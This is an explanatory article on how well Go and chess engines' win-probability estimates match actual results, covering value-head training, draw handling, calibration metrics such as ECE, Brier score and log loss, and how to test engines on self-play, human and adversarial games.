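# Calibration of game engines' win-probability estimates in self-play, human and adversarial games

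## What an engine's win probability predicts

Go and chess engines assign a number to every position they examine. In Go, it is usually the percentage chance that one side will win from there. Chess engines traditionally show an advantage in pawns, though that figure now usually corresponds to a probability too. Players use these numbers to review their games, looking for moves where the percentage dropped. An engine is well calibrated if its percentages match the results, so that the favoured side wins from about 70% of the positions it rates at 70%. How well they match depends heavily on who plays the remaining moves.

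In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround. White also receives komi, typically 7.5 points, to compensate for moving second, and the half point rules out ties. Chess allows draws, and most games between top engines end in one. The best-known engines today are KataGo for Go, and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) and Stockfish for chess.

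### The network and the search

KataGo and Lc0 both follow a design that *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described for the Go program AlphaGo Zero. A neural network takes in the position and returns a probability for each possible move, which is a first guess at which moves are worth examining, and a value $v$ between −1 (the player to move is sure to lose) and +1 (sure to win). The value converts to a win probability of $(1+v)/2$, so a value of 0.4 means 70%. The part of the network that produces $v$ is called the value head, and its output for a position, without looking ahead to later moves, is called the raw value.

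Before it moves, the engine does look ahead, one visit at a time. A visit starts at the position on the board and walks down a tree of possible continuations. At each step it takes the move with the highest sum of two terms. In KataGo's version, which Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out, the sum for a move $c$ is

$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum N}}{1+N(c)}$$

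Here $V(c)$ is the average value found so far behind the move, $P(c)$ is the network's first guess, $N(c)$ is the number of earlier visits to the move, and $\sum N$ is the total number of visits to all available moves. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the running average of every position along the path. After 1,000 visits, the displayed percentage, called the searched value, is an average over roughly a thousand later positions. Except near the end of the game, none of the searched lines reaches a finished game, so the searched value is an average of forecasts, not a count of wins.

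The displayed win probability is an average over search visits, so it also responds slowly to new findings. *On the accuracy of winrates*, by a Go player with the forum name moha, describes a move that stands at 70% after a few thousand visits, when the search finds a refutation that makes its correct value 30%. If the first 4,000 visits averaged 70% and the next 1,000 all return 30%, the displayed value is still 62%.

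### What the training target makes the number mean

The value head is trained on the results of games that the engine plays against itself (self-play). AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. It chose every move by search and stored every position. At the end of each game, it scored the game and labelled each stored position with the final result $z$, which was +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost. In its first three days, the program played 4.9 million such games at 1,600 visits per move. Training moved the network's $v$ towards the labels, and the improved network played the next batch.

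The part of the training loss that concerns the value is $(z-v)^2$. Take a position from which the player to move wins two self-play games in three. Two thirds of the labels are +1 and one third are −1, so a network that outputs $v$ there pays on average

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1-v)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1-v)^2 = v^2 - \tfrac{2}{3}v + 1$$

The slope, $2v - \tfrac{2}{3}$, is zero at $v = \tfrac{1}{3}$, which is the average label and converts to a win probability of two thirds. The loss there is still 8/9 because the game's result remains uncertain. Predicting a certain win for the favourite ($v = 1$) gives a higher loss, 4/3. KataGo's training instead uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result. Its average, $-\tfrac{2}{3}\log q - \tfrac{1}{3}\log(1-q)$, is also smallest at $q = \tfrac{2}{3}$, so the network's output estimates the win probability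 under either formula.

The derivation assumes many copies of one position, but outside the opening the network hardly ever sees the same position twice. It has to average over positions it treats as alike, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on that grouping. Labels are also scarce. Wu points out that each game supplies a single noisy result, and KataGo's main run drew about 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, or about 57 positions per label on average. As moha noted, a large enough network could memorise a limited set of games and output only 0% and 100%. Its percentages would then be useless even though its training loss was close to zero.

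The labels also determine whose games the estimate describes. They come from games played with search, so the raw value is a forecast about a far stronger player than the network alone. AlphaGo Zero's network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it picked moves without search, while the full program reached 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point gap means a 75% chance of winning. In KataGo's training games, the search ran to 600 visits, later 1,000, on a quarter of the turns and to only 100, later 200, on the others, with some deliberate randomness that shifts the results a little. Running KataGo for 50,000 visits on a position therefore still gives an average of forecasts about games played at a few hundred visits a move.

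### Draws, and why one number was not enough

A half-point komi rules out draws in Go, so the average result and the probability of winning determine each other. Chess has draws, so the average result no longer determines the probability of winning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) adapts the design to chess as AlphaZero and labels a draw $z = 0$. The value $v$ then estimates the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, and $(1+v)/2$ estimates the expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw.

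Lc0 worked this way until July 2019, and every Lc0 network since then has given separate probabilities of win, draw and loss (WDL). The sample output in LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* is 395, 324 and 281, in thousandths, which makes an expected score of 0.395 + 0.324/2 = 0.557. An invented position with 134, 846 and 20 has the same expected score, 0.134 + 0.846/2 = 0.557, so a network with a single output would give $v = 0.114$ for both. But the player to move has a predicted 28% chance of losing from the first position and 2% from the second. The predicted chances of winning are 39.5% and 13.4%, so it would be wrong to read 55.7% as the chance of winning in either position.

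A single evaluation near the middle of the scale does not show how likely a draw is, as two drawn games from the 17th season of the Top Chess Engine Championship illustrate. In game 53 of the final, Stockfish displayed 0.0 for every move from move 22 on, while Lc0 kept its estimated probability of a draw below one half until move 50. In game 71, Lc0 estimated from early on that a draw was nearly certain.

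Stockfish still reports its evaluation in pawns, but its developers have tied the unit to a probability. According to the Stockfish documentation, +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means equal chances of winning and losing, with a draw almost certain. A 50% win probability is therefore a large advantage in Stockfish's terms, while a 50% expected score may be a dead draw. Engines rarely specify the opponent their probabilities assume, but Stockfish's documentation does. Its figures come from games of Stockfish against itself, at 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, and the chances would differ against a weaker opponent.

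### Calibration, picking winners and playing well

An engine's estimates are calibrated if, for every probability $p$, the side given probability $p$ wins a fraction $p$ of those positions. This is a property of a group of positions. Suppose an engine gives Black 60% in 1,000 positions, of which Black always wins 600 and always loses 400. The engine is perfectly calibrated on that group, although 60% is not the winning frequency of any single position in it. A better engine could tell the two kinds of position apart. It would also be calibrated, and its estimates would be more informative.

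Calibration is therefore different from picking the right winner. If favourites win 70% of a set of games, an engine that gives every favourite a 70% chance is calibrated and one that gives every favourite 90% is not, even though both pick the same winners. An engine that always gave Black a 50% chance would also be calibrated if Black won half of the games, but it would never favour either player.

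Playing well depends mostly on knowing which move is better, and much less on knowing by how much. An engine that turned every 60% into 75% and every 70% into 85% would still rank the moves the same way and usually choose the same ones. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a network trained on human games predicted the results of professional games better than a self-taught network of the same architecture, yet the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training.

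### One position, four correct probabilities

A win-probability estimate is checked against a reference outcome, which can be the result of self-play, perfect play, human games, or games against a particular opponent. The correct probability for an empty 19 by 19 Go board with a komi of 7.5 is different for each.

An engine's win probability is most nearly a forecast of its results in self-play. Fairbairn, in *AI komi*, reported that Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine built on the AlphaGo Zero method, gave Black a 42.7% chance of winning and White 57.3% before the first move. Those figures refer to Leela Zero's games against itself, but checking their accuracy would require counting the results of those games.

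Under perfect play the probability can only be 0% or 100%. *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, which KataGo's author David Wu posted in 2020 as lightvector, uses KataGo's play to estimate that the fair komi on the full board is 7 points under Chinese rules. If perfect play also leaves Black exactly 7 points ahead, which nobody has proved, Black loses by half a point at a komi of 7.5 and the correct probability is 0%. A small change in the rules can reverse this answer. On the 9 by 9 board, KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* puts Black 7 points ahead before komi with best play, so Black's win probability would be 100% at a komi of 6.5 and 0% at 7.5. In chess, the common belief is that perfect play from the starting position is a draw, which would mean a win probability of 0% and an expected score of one half.

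In Go4Go's *komi statistics*, from a database of human professional games as of November 2017, Black had won 9,025 games at this komi and White 10,012, so Black's share was 47.4%. This is expected to be closer to even than Leela Zero's 42.7% because, as lightvector explained in the 2018 thread, a fixed advantage turns into a win more reliably when both players are stronger.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo by an adversary, a program trained only to beat one fixed engine, its victim. KataGo's best-known weakness is that it misjudges cyclic groups, which are chains of stones that loop round and join themselves. When such an adversary plays Black against its victim, it wins most of the games. The correct win probability for Black at the start of the game is then far above one half, although the engine's own estimate slightly favours White.

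### The 2018 dispute

Soon after the new Go engines reached home computers, Bill Spight argued in the thread *On the accuracy of winrates* (Life in 19x19 forum, 9 August 2018) that the bots' percentages are "not actually win rates of anything known", so if a bot gives White 60%, playing the position out 10,000 times under known conditions would not produce about 6,000 wins for White. Spight proposed comparing an engine's estimates at different amounts of search. In one game, doubling the search setting of the ELF network (Facebook's replication of the AlphaGo Zero approach) moved the estimate by 3 points or more in 11 of 137 positions. Such differences give only a minimum for the error, because two estimates can agree and both be wrong.

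A member called dfan answered that the number does have a unit, because AlphaGo Zero is trained to predict the fraction of games it would win against itself from the position. The network only approximates that fraction, which shifts as the engine improves, so dfan did not claim that 62.4% means 624 wins in 1,000. Another member, Vance, suggested testing the number by finding 1,000 positions at 60%, having the bot play them all out, and counting the wins. Spight accepted dfan's account of what the number means, having taken "winrate" to be the result of random or half-random playouts, as in older programs. But Spight said that how well the number predicts self-play was "still an open question".

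Meanwhile, some players had begun to check such estimates by counting wins. Uberdude relayed the results of two matches from a discussion among programmers. In one position, ELF gave a side a 4% chance of winning, but that side won 11 of 50 games (22%) at 1,600 visits a move. A 4% chance predicts two wins, so 11 is far too many for luck. In another position, Leela Zero's estimate was 25% and the side won 22% of 170 games, a difference well within chance. ELF had put that same position at 1%. These are weak tests of calibration because each covers a single position and the ELF network was running inside Leela Zero's program. The players had also picked positions for their extreme estimates, so some drift back towards the middle was likely, as Spight said.

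moha thought the comparison itself was mistaken. Self-play contains random move choices, which push results towards 50%, so perhaps ELF's 4% was better understood as a guess at who would win with perfect play. Spight replied that a probability has to assume somebody's errors, and that from what Spight had heard these were the bot's own errors in self-play. On this point the training procedure favours Spight, and moha had already named the difficulty: neither ELF nor any other bot had trained on the results of perfect play.

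## How to measure calibration

A full calibration test extends Vance's 2018 plan of playing positions out and counting the wins. The tester chooses whose games to use, samples positions from them, and records the engine's forecast and the result for each position. They then sort the forecasts into bins, plot forecasts against results, compute a score, and estimate how much that score could vary by chance.

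### Collecting forecasts and results

The first step is to choose the reference outcome, because it determines which data to collect. Testing against self-play requires games the engine played against itself at a stated number of visits. Testing against human results requires human games with recorded player ratings. Testing against perfect play requires only positions with proven results, not full games. Pooling all three would still produce a calibration error, but nobody could tell from it what the engine got wrong.

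Testers can take results from finished games or replay one position many times. A finished game gives a result for every position in it with no further play, so testers can gather thousands of positions and check them in groups. Replaying a position measures its own win frequency, which can expose errors that average out over a group. But measuring a position with a 60% win probability to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,000 games.

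The rule for picking positions should not depend on the forecast, as the rule in the ELF matches did. Taking every twentieth move of every game avoids this. The network should not have trained on the games either, since it may have memorised some of the results.

The raw value and the searched value are different forecasts, so each needs its own test, with the number of visits noted. Every forecast should be recorded from White's side, because recording only the favourite's chance can hide a bias towards one colour. Suppose an engine overrates White by 3 percentage points everywhere. White wins 57% of the positions where the engine gives White 60%, and 37% of those where it gives White 40%. In the second group, Black is the favourite and wins 63% against a forecast of 60%. If the two groups are equally large, 60% favourites win exactly 60% of the time, and the error does not show.

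### The reliability curve and expected calibration error

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made this kind of comparison for 85 forecasts of rain, sorting them into five classes by stated probability and listing how often it rained in each. After forecasts of 80% or more, it rained half the time. A reliability curve plots such a table, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Among positions where the engine favours a side, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence.

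Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, note that no finite sample can check calibration at every probability, because forecasts vary continuously. Hardly any two are equal, so testers group similar forecasts into bins. If bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ positions, with average forecast $p_k$ and observed win frequency $q_k$, the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues credit to Naeini and colleagues (2015), is

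$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,|p_k - q_k|$$

An invented engine gives these results on 1,000 positions:

| Forecast | Positions | Won | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 400 | 228 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 216 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 273 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.029, so the forecasts are off by about 3 percentage points on average. The engine is slightly underconfident at 55% and overconfident at 75% and 95%, but the ECE doesn't show this because it uses absolute gaps. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.04 here. They point out that a reliability curve does not show how many samples are in each bin. The plot should therefore include the counts, since a point based on 3 positions otherwise looks as reliable as one based on 3,000.

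Adding ten positions that the engine forecast at 0.95 but lost brings the top bin to 273 wins in 310 positions, a frequency of 0.881, and widens its gap to 0.069. The ECE rises by less than one percentage point, to about 0.038, although the engine has failed completely on 1% of the sample. If those ten positions share a feature, such as a cyclic group on the board, the tester will find the failure only by scoring positions with that feature separately. Among those ten positions, the gap is 0.95.

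The engine's side won 717 of the original 1,000 positions, so a program that always answered 71.7% would have an ECE of zero.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. It rises when forecasts are miscalibrated and also when they fail to separate likely wins from likely losses. Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the figure that most people now report. The invented engine scores 0.184, compared with 0.25 for a program that always forecasts 50%.

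Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts. The derivation, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out for forecasts in bins, starts from the average penalty within one bin. A share $q_k$ of the positions are wins and cost $(1-p_k)^2$ each. The rest are losses and cost $p_k^2$ each. The sum simplifies:

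$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second is the unavoidable noise of a bin whose positions win with frequency $q_k$. Averaged over the bins, that noise equals the noise of the whole sample minus the spread of the bins around the overall win rate $\bar y$, which gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n}(q_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n}(p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

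For the invented engine, uncertainty is 0.717 × 0.283 = 0.2029, resolution is 0.0198 and reliability is 0.0009, so the Brier score is 0.2029 − 0.0198 + 0.0009 = 0.184. Despite the name, a smaller reliability value is better. Resolution measures how well the engine separates positions that its side tends to win from positions that it tends to lose. The program that always answers 71.7% has perfect reliability and no resolution, so its score is 0.2029. A forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, and here resolution is about 20 times larger. For this reason *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of automated judges, treats the Brier score and log loss as its main results and ECE as a secondary check.

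The uncertainty term depends on the games, not the engine. A sample full of one-sided games has a lower Brier score regardless of who makes the forecasts, so comparing raw scores across two samples is not very informative. The decomposition is also exact only when all forecasts in a bin are equal. The ten lost positions raise the score only from 0.184 to 0.191. They double the reliability term to 0.0019, which is still easy to overlook.

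### Log loss and confident mistakes

KataGo's training uses log loss, a logarithmic penalty that forecasters often call the ignorance score. Good proposed it in 1952, according to *A Probabilistic Model for Predicting Shot Success in Football* (2021). If an engine gives a position a win probability of 0.95 and loses, its log loss is 3.0 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). At 0.99 the loss is 4.6 nats, and at 0.9999 it is 9.2. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.90, 0.98 and 1.00, so the Brier score hardly distinguishes a mistake made with confidence from one made with near certainty.

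The invented engine's average log loss is 0.547, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip. Adding the ten losses at 0.95 raises it to 0.571. Had the engine given those ten positions 0.9999, the average would be 0.633, and 1% of the positions would have erased more than half of the engine's advantage over a coin flip. Log loss was therefore a sensitive measure for the researchers who trained adversaries against KataGo and tracked it move by move.

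*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended Murphy's decomposition to log loss and every other proper score, meaning any score that a forecaster minimises on average by stating the true probabilities. The invented engine's log loss consists of 0.596 of uncertainty, minus 0.054 of resolution, plus 0.005 of reliability. The 95% bin contributes about four fifths of the reliability term for log loss, compared with about half for the Brier score.

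If a program rounds a side's win probability from 99.96% to 100% and that side loses, the log loss of the whole sample is infinite. Testers therefore usually cap forecasts at some limit such as 0.9999. They should state the cap, because it can determine the result. A high log loss alone does not show whether the engine was miscalibrated or the games were hard to predict.

### Draws

In chess, the tester needs a rule for counting draws. The earlier forecast of 13.4% win, 84.6% draw and 2% loss has an expected score of 55.7%. Suppose it is exactly right over 1,000 positions. If draws count as half a win, the observed score is also 55.7%. If only wins count, the observed frequency is 13.4%, and the forecast looks 42 points too high. If the tester throws out the draws, 134 wins and 20 losses remain, so the frequency is 87% and the forecast looks 31 points too low.

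Counting a draw as half a point is right for an engine that displays an expected score, but it affects both the Brier score and log loss. The uncertainty term of the Brier score becomes the variance of the results, which is 0.035 here, instead of $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, which would be 0.247. Log loss is 0.693 for a certain draw forecast at exactly 50%, the same as for a game equally likely to be won or lost, even though the forecast of the draw could not have been better.

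An engine that outputs separate probabilities of win, draw and loss allows a stricter test. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) distinguishes two ways to extend calibration error to several outcomes. Top-label error checks only the outcome the forecaster thought most likely. Between strong chess engines that is usually the draw, so an engine could pass a top-label test even if it divides the remaining probability badly between winning and losing. Marginal error checks each outcome separately, which for chess means separate reliability curves for wins, draws and losses.

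Brier's original formula works for any number of outcomes because it adds up the squared errors of all the stated probabilities. Log loss also works unchanged because it uses only the probability given to the actual outcome. For example, Lc0's sample forecast of 39.5% win, 32.4% draw and 28.1% loss has the same expected score as a forecast of 13.4%, 84.6% and 2%. If both positions end in draws, the squared error of the expected score is 0.003 for each forecast, but the three-way Brier scores are 0.692 and 0.042, and the log losses are 1.13 and 0.17.

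Neither score takes into account that a draw lies between a win and a loss. The ranked probability score (RPS) does. *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018) credits it to Epstein (1969) and gives a formula that for three outcomes becomes

$$\mathrm{RPS} = \tfrac12\left[(p_W - a_W)^2 + (p_W + p_D - a_W - a_D)^2\right]$$

where $p_W$ and $p_D$ are the forecast chances of a win and a draw, and $a_W$ and $a_D$ are 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 otherwise. If a game ends in a win, forecasts of 60, 25 and 15% and of 60, 15 and 25% have equal Brier scores and equal log losses, but the RPS prefers the forecast with more weight on the draw (0.091 against 0.111).

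Constantinou and Fenton argued in 2012 that football forecasts should be scored with the ranked probability score (RPS). Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replied that one result cannot show which of two forecasts was better, since that depends on the unknown probabilities behind the match. Wheatcroft argued that a score should identify the true probabilities from as few matches as possible. In two simulation experiments, one based on bookmakers' odds for real matches, log loss needed fewer matches to do this than the RPS or the Brier score. This is a reasonable argument for using log loss in chess too, provided the tester has dealt with forecasts of exactly zero.

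### Positions from one game share one result

Sixty positions from one game share one result. An engine that misjudges the game may be wrong at all sixty, and a formula that treats the positions as independent will then overstate the evidence that the engine is miscalibrated.

For example, the invented engine won 273 of the 300 positions in its top bin, all forecast at 0.95. If the positions are independent, a 95% interval for the true frequency runs from 87.8% to 94.2%, and the engine is overconfident. If they instead come from 100 games, with three positions from each, the engine won 91 games and lost 9. The interval then runs from 85.4% to 96.6%, which includes 95%, so the result is no longer evidence of overconfidence.

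Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, measured the effect of plays in the same game sharing one result. They used a simplified American football in which the ball moves one step left or right at random on each play, so the exact win probability can be computed. They fitted win-probability models to 4,101 simulated games of 56 plays each. A model fitted to those plays was as accurate as one fitted to 56% as many plays with independent results. When they computed 90% confidence intervals by resampling single plays, the intervals contained the true probability 60% of the time. Resampling whole games raised that to 71%, and also resampling plays within each game raised it to 76%. Part of the remaining shortfall comes from fitting a model, which a test of a finished engine does not have to do, but resampling by game was better than resampling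 single plays in every comparison.

For an engine, the tester randomly draws as many games as the sample contains, with replacement, keeps all the sampled positions from each drawn game, and recomputes the ECE or the Brier score. The middle 95% of the values from a thousand repetitions form the interval. Using one position per game would also remove the dependence between positions, but Brill and colleagues found that a model fitted to every play did much better than one fitted to a single play per game.

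Games can also depend on each other. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) collected 16.1 million occurrences of 1,661 opening positions from 8.99 million online chess games. Games that reached two or more of the positions supplied 70% of the occurrences. Park also gave less weight to repeated games by the same account and clustered the standard errors by opening family, since related positions share context. Engine self-play needs similar care when many games start from the same opening.

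### The number of bins and the size of the sample

ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated engine, because observed frequencies scatter around the true ones and the formula counts every deviation as an error. With the invented sample of 1,000 independent positions in three bins, such an engine would have an ECE of about 0.017 on average. If each game supplied three positions, all in the same bin, the average would be about 0.029. The invented engine's ECE is also 0.029, so under that sampling it is no evidence of miscalibration.

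Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 samples and 15 bins of equal width. The measured error was systematically large. Bins with equal numbers of samples had less bias. They also proposed using as many bins as possible while the observed frequencies still rise from each bin to the next. In choosing among three methods of correcting a network's probabilities, this rule led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for 7 of 10 networks, compared with 3 of 10 for the standard ECE. For a game engine, bins with equal numbers of samples need to be made narrower near 0 and 1, where many forecasts lie, because a single bin from 0.97 to 1.00 would mix positions with a 3% risk of losing and positions with a 0.01% risk.

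Too few bins cause the opposite error, an underestimate of miscalibration. In an example from *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025), half the forecasts are 0.45 and half are 0.55, while the true frequencies are 0.05 and 0.95. Each forecast is wrong by 40 percentage points, but if one bin covers everything from one third to two thirds, its average forecast and average frequency are both 0.5, so the measured error is zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that, leaving sampling noise aside, binning can lower the measured calibration error but not raise it. On the ImageNet image collection, they measured an error of about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins for a network whose real error was at least twice that.

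The best number of bins depends on the sample size and the size of the error to be detected. In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) derives a maximum number of bins for forecasts of continuous quantities, which grows with the square of the sample size and the fourth power of the error. With 5,000 samples and an error of 0.127, the maximum is 303 bins. The same trade-off between bins, sample size and detectable error applies to forecasts of wins and losses, although the formula does not carry over directly.

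For the squared error, Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from the weather literature that subtracts the expected noise from each bin. If the positions are treated as independent, this cuts the invented engine's reliability term from 0.0009 to 0.0004. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins. They fit a function that corrects the forecasts on four fifths of the data, measure how much it improves a suitable loss on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been the test set. On average, no correction can improve perfectly calibrated forecasts, and a badly fitted one can only make the estimated calibration error too low.

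Berta and colleagues compared the methods on real classifiers' forecasts with newly drawn labels, so that they knew the true error. Most methods that estimate the frequencies and the error from the same data overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of the trials, while the new variants did so in 13 to 34%. The method tends to underestimate the error, typically recovering 84% of the true absolute error. It also gives separate figures for overconfidence and underconfidence. With game data, each fifth of the data has to consist of whole games, or the correction will train on results it is later tested on.

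### Late positions make the average look better

A tester can change an engine's ECE and Brier score just by sampling more endgames, because forecasting is easy once a game is decided. If we add 1,000 late positions to the invented sample, all forecast at 0.999, and the engine won 999 of them, the ECE falls from 0.029 to 0.0145 and the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.0925, although the engine is no better on the original positions.

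Splitting the sample by move number prevents this, and it can also reveal errors that cancel out when all moves are pooled. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared chess engine games with human games at a similar rating and found that humans and engines convert an advantage into a win more often when they gain it later. An engine that underestimated this effect could be overconfident early and underconfident late, yet have a pooled reliability curve close to the diagonal. Brill and colleagues' fitted win probabilities for simulated football were also much more biased at the beginning of the game.

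Long games also dominate the sample if the tester takes every twentieth move. A Go game of 300 moves supplies 15 positions, while one that ends by resignation at move 100 supplies 5. Giving each game the same total weight corrects for this, and the tester should choose the weighting before seeing the results.

### When the new games are different

A measured calibration error applies to games like those in the sample. New games can differ because different positions arise, or because the same position leads to a win more or less often. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, reweighting the old data can handle a change in the inputs, here the positions, if each input still has the same chance of each outcome and the old data cover the new inputs. A tester could in principle reweight a self-play sample with a few lopsided positions to estimate the engine's calibration in self-play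 games with many of them. Replacing the engine with human players changes the win chances, so reweighting self-play results is not enough and the tester needs human games.

Recent work on image classifiers shows that a correction fitted on the original data can help very little when the data changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by one fitted number to make its probabilities more or less extreme, on satellite images. When the number was fitted on clear images, the ECE on heavily clouded ones rose from 0.400 to 0.403. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and improved calibration on changed data by adding a few unrelated images to the set used to fit the correction. But on several tasks this made calibration on the original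 data worse.

A correction that uses only the engine's estimate can't be accurate for both self-play and human games if the same estimate corresponds to a different win rate in each. Suppose the side that an engine puts at 70% wins 70% of the time in self-play and 62% of the time between amateurs. Any single corrected value will be off by at least 4 percentage points for at least one of them.

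## Testing the estimate on the engine's own games

An engine's estimate should match results best in its own games, because those are what its network learned to predict. If it is miscalibrated even there, an unfamiliar opponent can't be the cause. Either the network learned to predict its training results poorly, or those results differ from the ones the engine gets when it plays normally.

### Setting up the test

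The tester uses one network for both sides in every game, since later networks from the same training run play differently. Both sides get the same fixed number of visits per move, say 800, because a time limit would make the visit count depend on the computer. The tester also turns off resignation, because the recorded result of a resigned game comes from the engine's own estimate.

An engine that always plays its most-visited move will produce more or less the same game from the same start, so each game needs its own opening. The openings can come from an opening book, which is a file of starting positions. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) lists self-play from such books as a new feature. The book should include lopsided openings. If every game starts level, most early forecasts will be near 50%, and the test will provide little evidence about a 70% forecast on move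 10. Engine matches often play each opening twice with colours reversed, but this adds nothing when both sides are the same program.

At every move, the program logs the raw value and the searched value. When the game ends, it adds the result to each row, so the tester can plot one reliability curve for the raw values and another for the searched values.

The number of games sets the smallest error the test can detect. At a forecast of 70%, even 8,000 independent results leave an uncertainty of about 1 percentage point either way. *SAI* (2019) describes a Go program that also learned from self-play. Each of three strong networks played itself 100 times at 1,000 visits and a komi of 7.5, and White won more than half of the games, as expected at that komi. But 100 games fix a win rate only to within about 10 points, so they can't show whether 57% or 50% is the correct forecast.

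The visit count changes both the forecast and how well the two players handle the rest of the game. To separate these effects, a tester can first keep the games fixed and recompute the forecasts at 100, 800 and 10,000 visits, then keep the forecasts fixed and play on from the same positions again at different visit counts.

### How training games differ from ordinary ones

Even a network that fits its training data perfectly can fail this test, because engines play their training games with deliberate randomness. In AlphaGo Zero's self-play, the program chose each move with a probability proportional to $N^{1/\tau}$, where $N$ is the number of visits the move received in the search and $\tau$ is a setting called temperature. Suppose three moves received 800, 150 and 50 visits. At a temperature of 1, the program plays them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. At 0.5, it plays them 96.2%, 3.4% and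 0.4% of the time, and near zero it always plays the first. AlphaGo Zero used a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves and close to zero after that. It also mixed random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's initial move probabilities for the current position, so that the search would sometimes examine moves it would otherwise ignore.

The training data also come from older versions of the engine. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from the latest 500,000 games, which is 20 batches of 25,000. The network generating them could change more than once over that span, since a new network took over whenever it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a similar queue of games for chess, in which new games are slightly better than those already stored.

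In Go, both effects should make the network underconfident. Random moves give the losing side extra chances, and weaker players convert an advantage less reliably, so the favourite wins fewer training games than it would in a test without randomness. In chess, draws can make the network overconfident instead. If White is slightly better in an endgame that good play would draw, Black will sometimes lose it because of random moves, and the network learns to predict wins that don't happen in ordinary games.

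### Lc0's temperature schedule

Early Lc0 networks had this problem because the developers copied AlphaZero's temperature of 1 but applied it to the whole game. In *Low draw rate in training games/data* (Ellis, 2018), a user reported that about 9% of training games ended in draws, against about 33% of recent match games. Ellis estimated that identical networks would draw about 34% of their games under match conditions. If so, random moves produced a winner in about a quarter of all training games, or roughly three quarters of those that should have been drawn.

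Temperature was probably not the whole cause. Another user in the thread reported that the draw rate had been rising steadily since version 0.7 fixed a serious training bug.

In a December 2018 TalkChess forum thread, *Alphazero news*, the member matthewlai, who worked on AlphaZero at DeepMind, wrote that the program chose moves at random, weighted by visit count, only up to move 30. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote Leela Zero, replied that this would explain much of Lc0's trouble with endgames. Lc0 rated drawn endgames as winnable because one side eventually blundered in its training games. A defender with a 5% chance of playing a losing move on each turn has an 87% chance of playing at least one in 40 turns.

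As a remedy, Lc0's developers tried turning off randomness in the endgame in a small test run called test53. According to Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019), that network was clearly weaker than test52, the run before it. The post doesn't explain why, but a contributor to Ellis's thread had already warned that the value head might need many decisive games to learn from. *Search-contempt* (2025), which proposes a different search for training games, reports that most of 100 chess games at a low temperature ended in draws, while 100 games at a higher temperature produced about as many decisive results as draws. Less randomness gives more accurate labels, but it also gives the network less variety to learn from. The test53 result measures playing strength, so it can't show whether the weaker network's forecasts were better calibrated.

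Lc0 settled on a temperature that falls during the game instead of dropping straight to zero, and version 0.25 added more ways to configure the decay. In Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, the developer Naphthalin says that tuning this schedule helped make the win, draw and loss forecasts more realistic, but gives no measurement of the improvement.

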